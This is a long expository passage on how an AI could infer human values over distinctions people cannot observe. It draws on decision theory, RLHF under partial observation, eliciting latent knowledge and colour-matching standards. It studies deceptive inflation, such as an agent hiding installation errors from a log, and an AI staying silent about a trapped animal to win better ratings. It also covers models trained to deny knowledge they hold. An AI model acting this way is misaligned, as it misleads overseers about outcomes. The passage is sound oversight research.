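*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* distinguishes a framework like Jeffrey's, which models beliefs and utilities, from the rule an agent uses to choose an act. People who disagree about the right rule can therefore agree on the averaging.

Suppose the staff value the class "fresh, no toxin" at −0.8, and an animal is calling in 20% of such cases. The original utility function fits, since 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8, but so do many other pairs of values:

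| Utility if no animal is calling | Utility if an animal is calling | Average | Net gain from freeing the animal at a cost of 1 | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −0.8 | 3 | Free it |
| −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1 | Ignore it |
| −1 | 0 | −0.8 | −2 | Keep it trapped |

An AI with the pair (−1, 0) would even give up as much as 1 unit of utility to trap an animal in the wall. In general, if the animal's distress changes utility by w, the two values are −0.8 − 0.2w without the distress and −0.8 + 0.8w with it, and any w fits.

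There are eight utilities but only four averages, one for each of the human's classes, so one such number remains undetermined in each class. If we assume that distress matters equally in every class, only w is left to determine. But that assumption is a further claim about values, since someone might think the animal matters less when customers are being poisoned.

We can't work out the value of distress by watching how the staff choose between classes. If an animal is calling 20% of the time in every class, the original utility function gives the four classes values of −0.8, −2.8, −10.8 and −12.8. If distress didn't matter, the values would be 0, −2, −10 and −12. The two sets differ only by a constant, which changes no decision, so the staff would make the same choices either way. The figure of −0.8 is therefore already a generous assumption.

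### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage faced a more general version of this problem in his 1954 theory of expected utility. He defined a state as a description of the world that leaves "no relevant aspect undescribed" (quoted in Modica, 1991, *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*). A consequence can include anything the person might care about. Taken literally, these definitions mean that a person makes only one decision, which is how to live. Savage thought this was highly unrealistic. People make smaller decisions in simplified settings, which he called small worlds, and they form a smaller world from a larger one by ignoring some distinctions between states.

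Richard Jeffrey's *Savage's Omelet*, put online in 2022, retells Savage's best-known example. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you have to decide what to do with a sixth, which might be rotten. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. A six-egg omelet counts as a single consequence, even though its value could depend on other things, such as whether a guest is allergic to eggs.

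To determine when a choice in the small world agrees with the choice the person would make in the large one, Savage treated each small-world consequence as an act in the large world. The value of the omelet is then its expected utility over everything the small world leaves out. This method calculates coarse utilities from fixed detailed ones, but in the warehouse we have the coarse utilities and need the detailed ones.

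Savage wasn't satisfied with his solution. He wrote that it "seems incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) notes that Savage also called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

Modica did without the large world. He described a person who knows only their own simplified model but suspects that it leaves something out. In the usual theory, a consequence is worth as much as an act that leads to it in every state. Modica's person values a good consequence more than an act that is supposed to guarantee it, because something unforeseen could spoil the result. They value a bad consequence less than an act that is supposed to lead to it. A number between 0 and 1 measures how far the person trusts the model.

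Suppose the staff's trust is 0.9, and an act is worth the same as its consequence when the consequence has a utility of −5. An act that should lead to a consequence worth 0 is then worth −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5. This is a reasonable way to allow for surprises, but it makes the same adjustment whether the missing fact is an animal's distress or its pleasure.

### What growing awareness leaves open

Economists have also studied what people should do after the surprise. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) define each state by the consequence that every available act would have. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence adds five states to the original four, for a total of 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead gives 2³ = 8, because each original state splits in two according to which consequence the new act would have.

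Karni and Vierø assume that when a person discovers a new consequence, their attitude to known risks stays the same, so they rank lotteries over the old consequences as before. They also assume that the person keeps any preference between acts that differ only in the old states. The old states therefore keep their relative probabilities. For example, if three old states have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a new state receives 0.1, the old ones fall to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. Ordinary Bayesian updating instead rules out states and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

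The new state's probability of 0.1 doesn't follow from the theory. Karni and Vierø argue that this is no worse than ordinary Bayesianism, which doesn't determine a person's initial probabilities either. The person also has to supply the utility of any new consequence, though the utilities of old consequences carry over.

Whether D can matter at all depends on how we describe the discovery. If D only splits the old states, the consequences and their utilities stay the same, and both halves of "fresh, no toxin" are worth −0.8. If "fresh, no toxin, animal calling" is a new consequence, its utility can be anything. The old consequence then has to mean the case without an animal, which is still worth −0.8. If the new one is worth −4, the class as a whole is worth 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × (−4) = −1.44, and we have given up the staff's old judgment. We would have to say that they were thinking only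 of buildings without trapped animals. That may be true, but the theory has no rule for choosing between the two descriptions.

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, points out that Karni and Vierø don't allow consequences to become more detailed, but his own theory does. When someone splits a consequence, the intact ones keep their utilities, up to a change of zero point and unit. If the staff split only "fresh, no toxin", the gaps between the other three classes' values would stay in the ratio 8 to 2, and the two new parts could have any values. D splits all four classes at once, so no class remains intact and the rule doesn't restrict the new values.

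Dietrich's theory doesn't require Jeffrey's averaging either. Someone can value a coarse consequence more highly than each of its parts. For instance, the staff might value "fresh, no toxin" at 0. After learning about trapped animals, they might value it at −4 with an animal and −0.5 without one, because they now worry about the walls. Dietrich calls this a dynamic dominance violation and attributes it to the person not having thought of the separate cases. He also describes a stricter standard, under which the value of a consequence is always the average of the values of its parts, but doubts that someone with limited awareness could meet it.

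This casts doubt on using −0.8 as a constraint. If the staff had never thought of an animal in the wall, their value for the class wasn't an average over cases with and without one, and they might withdraw it as soon as they heard about the animal. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2018) makes a related concession about beliefs, allowing a discovery to rule out states that the person previously thought possible. But an AI that can discard old judgments whenever it learns something new can justify almost any values, so the AI should keep the −0.8 until the staff withdraw it.

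Karni and Vierø (2016) later extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and assigned a utility to those unknown consequences. Like Modica's measure of trust, this utility describes an attitude to surprises in general. It could make the staff more willing to pay for a microphone, but the AI can't use it to work out what an animal's distress is worth.

### Equal values within a class

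The easiest way to fill in the missing numbers is to give both halves of each class the same value. This reproduces every judgment the staff have made, whatever the probability of an animal, and adds no opinion they haven't expressed. De Blanc's method would also give both halves the same value if it compared the models only by the staff's sensor readings, because both halves would match the same old state.

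Assigning equal values is probably right for most distinctions that an AI can detect, such as the exact temperature of a shelf. But it sets w to exactly zero, which is as definite a claim as setting it to −4. As we saw in the last section, the staff's silence about the animal is not evidence that they don't care about it. Equal values are a sensible default when nobody has a reason to care about a distinction, but using that default doesn't show that D is such a distinction.

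### The simplest extension

Another idea is to choose the simplest utility function that agrees with the old judgments, which Kosoy discusses at the end of *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. Her reward functions are affine, so each has a graph like a flat board, and the old judgments fix the board's height only in some places. If you know its height only along a single line, the board can still tilt to either side. One natural choice is the function with the smallest norm, which is the board with the gentlest slope that fits the old judgments.

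The slope depends on how we measure distance. Kosoy notes that the natural distances in her theory don't come from an inner product, which defines lengths and angles in ordinary geometry, so several functions usually tie.

We can see why in the warehouse. A natural distance between two lotteries over the eight states is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The steepness of a utility function is then the gap between its highest and lowest values. The staff's class values run from −0.8 to −12.8, so this gap has to be at least 12. It is exactly 12 if D makes no difference in the best and worst classes and all other values stay between −12.8 and −0.8.

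This leaves a lot of freedom in the other two classes. "Spoiled, no toxin" has an average value of −2.8. We could give it −0.8 without an animal and −10.8 with one, so that distress lowers the value by 10. We could also give it −3.3 without an animal and −0.8 with one, so that distress raises the value by 2.5. All of these functions count as equally simple.

Ordinary Euclidean distance between the lists of eight probabilities does pick out a single function, but not a sensible one:

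| Class | Utility if no animal is calling | Utility if an animal is calling | Effect of distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, no toxin | 0.26 | −5.04 | about −5.3 |
| Spoiled, toxin | −13.86 | −8.56 | about +5.3 |

Under this function, distress is bad when the stock is good, and good when the stock is spoiled and toxic. The states without an animal make up 80% of each class, so adjusting them reaches the required averages with the least change. The states with an animal stay closer to the overall average of −6.8. The result would be the same for any fact with a probability of 0.2, whether or not it involved animals.

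Kosoy also suggests using Occam's razor, by choosing the function that the shortest computer program can describe. Since −2S − 10T is shorter than −2S − 10T − 4D, this will tend to give equal values again, unless the shortest description of many old judgments is a general rule about suffering that also covers D. Alternatively, we could average over many possible extensions, giving simpler ones more weight. Kosoy leaves both ideas for future research. Both depend on finding old judgments that are informative about animals, which the four class values aren't.

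### Reasons for nearby values

We could also place a new state between states that are already ranked. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) does this for an agent that can change its behaviour only a little at a time. If a goal is too far away, the algorithm adds an intermediate state and ranks it between the agent's current state and the goal. In the paper's example, an agent takes a random walk of 30 steps, and the goal is to end in a region centred on position 2. If the centre moves to 2.5, the agent can't reach the region with one small change in behaviour, so the algorithm adds a nearer target. This ranking makes sense because the new target is a step towards the goal, but an animal's distress doesn't lie between fresh stock and spoiled stock in that way.

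People's reasons are a better guide to which old judgments are relevant. Suppose the staff once heard a cat crying in a storeroom and gave up 4 units of utility to free it. If they did this because the cat was suffering, the same reason applies to the animal in the wall and suggests a w of about −4. If they did it because the noise was annoying, the reason doesn't apply to an animal they can't hear. To tell which reason they had, we can ask whether soundproofing the storeroom would have been just as good. People who were worried about the cat will say no, and they can answer without knowing anything about ultrasound.

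This approach can give D a value that the staff would recognize as their own. The AI can also use it to decide which of its many extra distinctions deserve attention, because few of them resemble anything people have ever given a reason for caring about.

However, people's stated reasons are not always their real ones, and reasons rarely determine an exact value. The animal in the wall might be a mouse, and people who rescue cats often set traps for mice. Someone might defend this difference by citing the mental lives of cats and mice, while someone else might decide on reflection that the traps were a mistake. The staff's earlier choices are consistent with both views. For a distinction unlike any people have met, there may be no similar judgments to start from.

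### Keeping several candidates and asking

When several utility functions remain plausible, the AI can delay choosing between them. Suppose it gives each of the three pairs in the first table a probability of one third, and then hears an animal. Opening the wall would change utility by 3, −1 or −2, which averages 0, so the AI has no reason to prefer either action. If it could first find out which pair the staff would accept, it would open the wall only for the pair (0, −4), and gain 3 × 1/3 = 1 on average. It should therefore ask if doing so reduces utility by less than 1. The answer would also settle what to do about every later animal, which makes asking worth much more.

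We can average the three results because the pairs assign the same values to all four classes, which gives them a common scale. If a candidate contradicted the staff's old judgments, we would first have to decide how one unit of its utility compares with one unit of the others'.

Kosoy mentions agents that estimate their rewards by asking humans, and notes that answering takes effort, so an agent can't ask continuously. The problem is worse here because extra facts quickly multiply the number of states, and nobody will answer a million questions. The AI could give both sides of most distinctions equal value by default and use people's reasons to decide which distinctions to ask about.

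A reply from the staff also differs from a microphone reading because the staff may form their opinion about the animal only when the AI asks, and the wording of the question can influence it. "An animal is trapped and calling for help" and "there is a 40 kHz signal from the north wall" could describe the same state but would probably get different answers. The AI can ask in several ways and check whether the answers agree. If they don't, it should keep more than one candidate. A later section considers whether the judgments of hypothetical, fully informed people would settle such disagreements.

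### Checking a proposed set of values

Any proposal should either reproduce the old judgments or come with a reason people would give them up. We can check whether it reproduces them by averaging the new values within each class. The pair (−0.8, −4) fails because it averages −1.44 rather than the staff's −0.8. Passing is only weak evidence for a proposal, since all three pairs in the first table pass. The AI shouldn't treat a failure as permission to overrule the staff, but it could tell them about the animal and ask whether they still stand by −0.8.

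Changing the probabilities within a class is also useful. Suppose building work nearby drives more animals into the walls, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.5. An AI that hears a particular animal should give the same advice as before, because the value of freeing it depends only on the difference between two states, neither of which has changed.

An AI that kept the value of the class fixed at −0.8 would fail this test. If the state without an animal is worth 0, the state with one would have to be worth −0.8 divided by the probability of an animal, which is −4 at a probability of 0.2, −1.6 at 0.5 and about −0.89 at 0.9. At 0.9, freeing the animal would gain less than the 1 it loses. The AI would leave animals in the wall because there were so many of them, although each one suffered as much as before. To avoid this, we should treat −0.8 as the value of the class when the probability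 is 0.2, and let the value change with the probability.

Once the class values can change, the three pairs no longer agree about them:

| Utilities without and with an animal | Class value at probability 0 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and −4 | 0 | −0.8 | −2 |
| −0.8 and −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

The AI may change these probabilities itself. Suppose it saves money by leaving a hole in the wall unsealed, which raises the probability of a trapped animal from 0.2 to 0.5. The stock stays the same, so the staff's old judgments provide no reason against this. The change is a loss of 1.2 under the pair (0, −4) but a gain of 0.3 under (−1, 0).

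The disagreement also suggests a good question for the staff. The AI could describe two buildings with equally fresh stock, one with no trapped animals and one where an animal is trapped half the time, and ask how much the staff would pay to use the first. They should pay up to 2 if the pair (0, −4) is right, and nothing if the two values are equal. If they preferred the building with the animals, that would support (−1, 0), though the AI should probably check that they had understood the question.

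## What goes wrong when training relies on what people can see

Asking the staff about hidden facts one at a time is slow, and the usual way of training AI systems on human preferences doesn't involve such questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two examples of a system's behaviour and choose the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the system to score highly on it.

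Training on people's choices applies the human's quotient by default. If two outcomes look the same to the people choosing, their choices can't depend on which one happened, so nothing in the data gives the two outcomes different rewards. The trapped animal can therefore be left out of the reward without anyone deciding that it doesn't count.

The classes can be even coarser than those of the human's quotient, because an evaluator usually runs no experiments and sees only one record of what the system did. If the staff rate the AI on the day it serves the stock, before anyone falls ill, it gets the same reward for a toxic batch as for a safe one.

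### Looking good and being good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from evaluators who see only part of what happened. They start from a standard model of an evaluator who sees everything. If the return G of a sequence of states is its total reward, this evaluator prefers sequence A to sequence B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

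where a higher β means more consistent choices. With β = 1, the evaluator chooses a sequence that is worth 2 more about 88% of the time. Since a bigger difference always gives a higher probability, we can work backwards from the choices to the differences. Enough comparisons therefore determine every return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

The evaluator in the new model sees only observations, such as a log file, and has beliefs about which sequences of states might have produced them. It chooses by the same formula, but replaces each return with its average under those beliefs, which we can call the apparent return. If developers ignore the difference, the reward model learns apparent returns, and training favours whatever policy (rule for choosing actions) looks best on average.

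An evaluator can overestimate some sequences and underestimate others. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a better one:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better than the other one, and the evaluator overestimates it more on average.
- Overjustification: the policy is really worse than the other one, but the evaluator underestimates it less on average.

For example, a student is overjustifying if they spend a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leave no time to plan the next step. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything.

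Lang and colleagues proved that, if each state always produces the same observation, at least one failure must occur whenever the policy that training selects looks better than the truly best policy but is worse. A policy's average apparent return minus its average true return equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This gap is larger for the selected policy, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the truly best one.

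In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software for a user who sees only a log. The agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit, which adds 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages during this second step. A hidden failure costs an extra 1, but it leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. The results depend on how likely the installation is to work and on how strongly the evaluator suspects a hidden failure when the log ends after the driver:

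| After installing the driver, the agent | True return (50% chance of success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent return | True return (10% chance of success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When the chance of success is 50%, the best policy is to try the installation and show any errors, but hiding them looks better to the evaluator. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the evaluator values its log at −2 on average. This overestimate of 3 occurs half the time, so the average overestimate is 1.5, and the result is deceptive inflation.

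When the next installation has only a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But the evaluator is so suspicious of a short log that it rates the agent higher for attempting the installation in full view. The attempt lowers the agent's true return by 3.5 units. Giving up true return to reassure the evaluator in this way is called overjustification.

In the first case, a more suspicious evaluator would help, because with these rewards hiding errors looks better than showing them only if the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/6. In the second case, no level of suspicion works, because the agent hides errors if suspicion is below 5/6 and attempts the installation openly if it is above 5/6.

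Lang and colleagues also trained agents on choices from a simulated evaluator, and the agents behaved as the theory predicted in this example. This confirms the algebra, but the simulated evaluator had exactly the beliefs the theory assumes, so the result can't show how often real people make such mistakes. There is some evidence about real people. In an early experiment, evaluators watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour. More recent experiments found that language models trained with RLHF could mislead people about the quality of the models' answers and programs when those people had limited time or skill.

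### What the ratings can't determine

Developers might be able to correct for evaluators' beliefs. For example, if they know that an evaluator thinks a short log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure, they can look for return functions that would produce the observed choices given that belief. Lang and colleagues proved that the choices fit exactly those return functions that equal the true one plus a constant and a function from a set they call the ambiguity. A function is in this set if it comes from adding up rewards for individual states and averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation.

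In the CUDA example, the evaluator's choices leave some ambiguity about the value function. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers both possibilities equally likely, we can add 100 to the value of success with errors suppressed and subtract 100 from the value of ordinary success without changing any of the evaluator's choices. An agent that maximized the altered function would suppress errors. When Lang and colleagues gave the reward model the evaluator's correct beliefs, the agent still suppressed errors in the 50% case. In the 10% case it found the best policy, which they attribute to luck because ambiguity remained there too.

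In another example, knowing the evaluator's beliefs solves the problem completely. An agent installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message by default, so its log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. The log is unambiguous if the agent does nothing, tries to install NumPy without Python and fails, or installs Python and then fails to install NumPy. Comparing the first two cases shows how much a failed attempt lowers the value. Adding that amount back to the value of the third gives the value of stopping after Python. We can then use the known average value of the ambiguous log to work out the value of a silent success. If no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns.

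The animal in the warehouse is like the CUDA example. As the last section showed, any weight w on its distress fits the values that the staff give to their classes, so the ambiguity includes every w. Modelling the staff's beliefs better doesn't narrow the list of candidates, and staff who have never thought of an animal in the wall have no belief about it to model.

An evaluator doesn't need better sensors if they know exactly what policy the AI follows and reason perfectly about the results. The policy's apparent and true returns are then equal, even if the evaluator observes nothing. For example, staff who knew that the AI opens the wall whenever it hears an animal could give it credit without hearing the animal. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since evaluators rarely know an AI's policy in such detail.

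### Beliefs about features

People also don't have beliefs about every possible sequence of states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes an evaluator who thinks in terms of a few features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security flaw. A program's true value is a weighted sum of its features. The evaluator's rating applies the same weights to the features she believes are present. If we know what she believed about each program, her ratings give us equations for the weights.

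In one example, an evaluator rates four programs by four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the program does its job. One program has a security flaw that she misses, so she believes none of the four has one. Her ratings would therefore be the same whatever weight she gives to security flaws. They fit a weight of +10 as well as −10, and a system trained with the positive weight would add security flaws because they raise its score.

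Showing her a fifth program with a flaw she notices fixes this. If it otherwise matches the program with the missed flaw, and she rates it 10 lower, then the weight on flaws is −10. That weight also applies to the missed flaw, even though she never corrects her mistake. In general, the ratings determine all values if the feature lists she believes the rated cases have can be combined to give the true feature list of every possible case. This condition is much like the rank test for sensors, with rated cases in place of readings.

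Likewise, the rescue of the cat in the storeroom helps determine the value of the animal's distress only if one of the staff's features is "an animal is suffering" rather than "crying that people can hear". Lang and Forré take the features as given, so we still have to ask the staff for their reasons.

Assumptions about values can replace some missing observations. In another example from Lang and Forré, a hand and a button occupy a small square grid, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. Pressing the button in one position could be worth +1 and pressing it in the mirror image −1. The evaluator's ratings wouldn't reflect the difference because the two positions look the same. Assuming that mirror images have equal value removes the ambiguity. In the warehouse, no such symmetry determines w.

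Nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about. Lang and Forré show that we can use a richer model instead if it can express every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. This may increase the ambiguity, because the ratings may not constrain the weight of an extra feature. If no ambiguity remains, the richer model gives the right values. For future experiments, they suggest taking the extra features from the internal representations of a large AI model. Researchers already use sparse autoencoders to turn such representations into features that people can interpret. The proposal would help with the animal only if some rated case involved the same feature.

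### The diamond and the two reporters

Another approach is to ask the AI what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, discusses why this is difficult. In its example, an AI operates the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses a series whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, and the video might look fine even though somebody has stolen the diamond and tampered with the camera.

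Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool them all. They also think it would be dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI itself. To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the camera no longer shows the room, so they propose adding a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions using the same internal calculations the AI uses to predict the video.

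We want the reporter to be a "direct translator", which expresses the AI's picture of the world in human terms. For instance, the AI might represent what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and picks the matching description. Such translations must exist for natural latents when both observers make the same predictions about the relevant observables.

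Training might produce a human simulator instead. This reporter works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. Developers can train a reporter only on cases where they are confident of the right answer, which leads to the following problem:

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label the case correctly? |
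|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| Theft with undetectable tampering | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

The direct translator and the human simulator both answer every usable training case correctly. People who label cases from their own observations give the same answer for any two states in the same human class, and so does the human simulator. Training could reward the direct translator for doing better only if the data included two states from one class with different, correct labels, but if people could supply those labels, the states wouldn't be in the same class. Labelling mistakes make matters worse, because if people label a case of tampering "yes", training rewards the human simulator for copying them.

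Developers could stage a theft without telling the people watching the camera, and label the case themselves. This would rule out a reporter that imitates the people at the camera, but not one that imitates the developers, who know about the staged thefts but could still miss a different one. Giving the evaluators better instruments helps in the same limited way, because training can then check more cases but still not all of them.

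Training might not produce the human simulator. The AI has already worked out what is happening, so translating its conclusions might be the easiest way to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible, but they want an argument that also holds in the worst case. They use a game in which one player proposes a training strategy and another looks for a possible world where it fails.

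The problem is closely related to translating values. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. But a direct translator can only answer questions that use concepts people already have. It could answer "Is any animal in the building suffering?" because the staff understand the question, even though they can't check the answer. A distinction that matches no human concept would first have to be explained.

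### Where proposed solutions stand

Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards a solution or clearly understand why the problem is hard. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved. More recent work has tested methods for getting knowledge out of language models, usually where researchers can check the answer.

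Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. The researchers gave an AI auditor various tools for guessing the secret. Many of the tools beat simple baselines, and the most effective ones supplied the beginning of an answer and let the model complete it. So knowledge that a model denies having can still be accessible. But the researchers knew when the auditor was right because they had planted the secrets themselves.

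*MechELK* (2026) looks inside the model instead. It locates internal features that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, tests whether they influence the model's answers, and only then uses them to extract the knowledge. The paper reports that this test produces 34% fewer false positives than reading the features directly. The test helps because a feature can correlate with the truth by accident. But a feature that tracks what people would believe could still pass, because it too can influence answers.

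*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses evaluators of varying quality. The model learns how its behaviour should depend on the quality of oversight, and developers then ask for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. Cases where good evaluators contradict poor ones should discourage the model from imitating the poor ones. However, the model could extend the pattern beyond the best evaluator in its training data in different ways. It could treat the ideal evaluator as someone who knows everything the model knows, or as someone only slightly more careful than the people who trained it. In the warehouse, no human evaluator can hear ultrasound, so their ratings contain no trend that leads to D.

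None of these methods meets ARC's standard, which is that nobody can find a counterexample to the training strategy. They may still be useful, because an AI that knows about the animal might tell us under ordinary questioning, but it is hard to know when to believe an answer we can't check.

### An AI's report as a human sensor

An honest answer about D gives the staff a new sensor, as the microphone does for the AI, so their quotient grows from 4 classes to 8. A direct translator would give that answer, but a human simulator would leave the staff with 4 classes because its answers depend only on what they could already see.

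The number of classes doesn't measure whether the staff understand the reports. As with the noisy toxin tests, they still have 8 classes if the AI gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. They would have 8 even if it were wrong every time, since they could learn to reverse its answers. But staff who trusted such an AI would always be wrong about the animal. To interpret the reports correctly, the staff need an independent check, such as borrowing a microphone for a day.

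Lang and colleagues leave such reports out of their analysis by assuming that observations depend only on the state of the world. They mention the case of an AI that manages someone's assets and says they are growing when they aren't. In the warehouse, we can see how ordinary ratings would discourage honest reports. Suppose the stock is fresh and safe, the staff care about animals as much as the original utility function says, and they know that 20% of walls contain one. The AI now hears an animal:

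| What the AI does | True utility | Staff's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing and leaves the wall closed | −4 | −0.8 |
| Proves there is an animal but leaves the wall closed | −4 | −4 |
| Opens the wall and frees the animal | −1 | −1 |

Saying nothing gets the highest rating, although it is 3 units worse than freeing the animal. The staff would want the rescue if they knew about the animal, so their values are not at fault.

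If half of all walls contained an animal, the staff would rate silence at −2, and the AI would do better by opening the wall. It would also do better by opening empty walls, unless it could prove they were empty, giving up 1 unit each time to remove the staff's suspicion. The warehouse therefore produces deceptive inflation at one probability and overjustification at another, and reports that the staff can trust would prevent both. An AI trained on incomplete ratings can also do active harm, for example by running the noisy fan, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes.

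These examples show that "what humans can observe" is a poor standard for choosing which distinctions to keep, because the AI partly controls it. If the translation keeps only the differences people can currently detect, an AI that never mentions the animal also removes the animal from the values it has to follow. We could instead count every distinction people would make if the AI answered all their questions honestly. The staff would then have all 8 classes, and their quotient would be nearly as fine as the AI's own. It would still be limited by which questions people can understand and think to ask.

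### Signs of a wrong erasure

Ratings can't directly reveal that they leave out a distinction people care about, but there can be other signs. The clearest is that people reverse their judgments after a new measurement. Suppose the staff rate two outcomes equally, then learn the microphone readings and change their minds about one of them. The two outcomes were in the same class even though the staff's values distinguish them.

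People also change their minds at random or because of how someone phrases the information, so a comparison helps. We could give one group the microphone readings and another group a fact that probably doesn't matter, such as the exact temperature of a shelf. If 40 out of 100 ratings change in the first group and 3 out of 100 in the second, the animal probably matters to the raters.

Evaluators can estimate how large the problem is by inspecting a random sample of cases in full. They first rate each case from the usual record, then rate it again after seeing everything the AI recorded. In the first version of the CUDA example, the average rating for a policy of hiding errors would fall from 4.5 to 3. Full inspections take a lot of work, but a small sample can reveal a large average error. If the AI's records are incomplete or false, the second rating will contain the same mistake.

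Another sign is that ratings improve while an independent measure of the outcome doesn't. If the staff's same-day ratings rise every month but as many customers as before fall ill the following week, the ratings probably don't reflect something about the toxin. There is no such measure for the animal's distress, because nobody ever encounters a consequence of it.

Developers can also look for ambiguity before anyone takes a new measurement. They can fit several reward models to the same ratings from different random starting settings and compare their outputs for states that differ only in D. If the outputs match on every rated case but the values for the animal's distress range from −10 to +10, the ratings don't determine its value, and someone should ask the staff about it. Matching values for the distress are much weaker evidence that the ratings do determine it, because models that all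 leave out D will also match perfectly.

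## Standard observers fixed by convention

One way to keep an AI from influencing which distinctions are kept is to agree in advance on a standard observer, whose powers of discrimination count for everyone. Institutions have had to make similar decisions about colour, food safety and police searches. None of these precedents involves AI, so they are not evidence of how an AI would behave, but they are old enough to show how each decision worked out.

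### An average eye

The spectrum of a light is the amount of power it has at each wavelength. The eye doesn't record all of this, because colour vision in daylight depends on only three types of receptor. Brainard and Stockman, in *Colorimetry*, explain that a person with normal colour vision can therefore match any light by mixing three fixed lights, called primaries. Sometimes the person has to add a primary to the light being matched, which counts as a negative amount. The amounts of the three primaries are the light's tristimulus values. Two lights with different spectra but the same tristimulus values look identical, and colour scientists call them metamers. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same as an almost pure yellow.

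In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) defined a standard observer, a hypothetical person with a published table of responses to each wavelength. The CIE's *Colorimetry* (2006) justifies the standard table as a way to compare measurements from different times and places.

The table came from experiments that W. D. Wright, with ten observers, and J. Guild, with seven, carried out independently in the late 1920s. Broadbent's *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard* reconstructs how Guild averaged the two sets of results, drew curves to fill the gaps between measurements, and moved stray points onto the curves. Nobody published the final smoothed figures, probably because of the rush to finish before the CIE's 1931 meeting. The averaging also hid some large differences between observers. When Wright's ten observers matched a standard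 white light, the red primary made up from 15% to 35% of the mixture, because their eyes contained different amounts of yellow pigment.

### What the standard observer erases

Suppose we record a spectrum every 10 nm from 400 to 700 nm, which takes 31 numbers. The standard observer reduces these to three weighted sums. Two spectra look the same to this observer if all three sums are zero for their difference. Three equations in 31 unknowns leave 28 dimensions of difference that the observer can't detect. By the same rank test as for the warehouse sensors, a linear utility function over spectra can still be computed from the three sums only if its 31 weights are a linear combination of the observer's three sets of weights.

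This loses nothing for someone who only cares how a paint looks. But a museum also cares how quickly a lamp fades a painting, and two lamps of the same colour can differ in how much damaging short-wavelength light they give out. The standard observer is also limited to looking, while a real person could often tell two metamers apart by holding a coloured filter in front of them.

In return, the definition gives exact classes, which an observer with limited precision lacks. Two lights match for the CIE's observer when the three numbers calculated for one equal the three calculated for the other. Real people follow the rules of matching less closely. According to *Impact of Color-Matching Primaries on Observer Matching* (2021), a third of the subjects in one classic experiment clearly broke the rule that adding one matching pair of lights to another gives a new match.

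### Why people with normal vision disagree

A simplified eye shows how two people can disagree about whether two lights match. Suppose a spectrum has four bands, and the eye has three receptors, each of which adds up the power in two neighboring bands: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4. An even light has a power of 2 in every band, and an uneven light has powers of 3, 1, 3 and 1. Ann's eyes let through 10% less of band 2 than average, and Ben's let through 10% more.

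| Observer | Receptor readings for the even light | Receptor readings for the uneven light |
|---|---|---|
| Average of Ann and Ben | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
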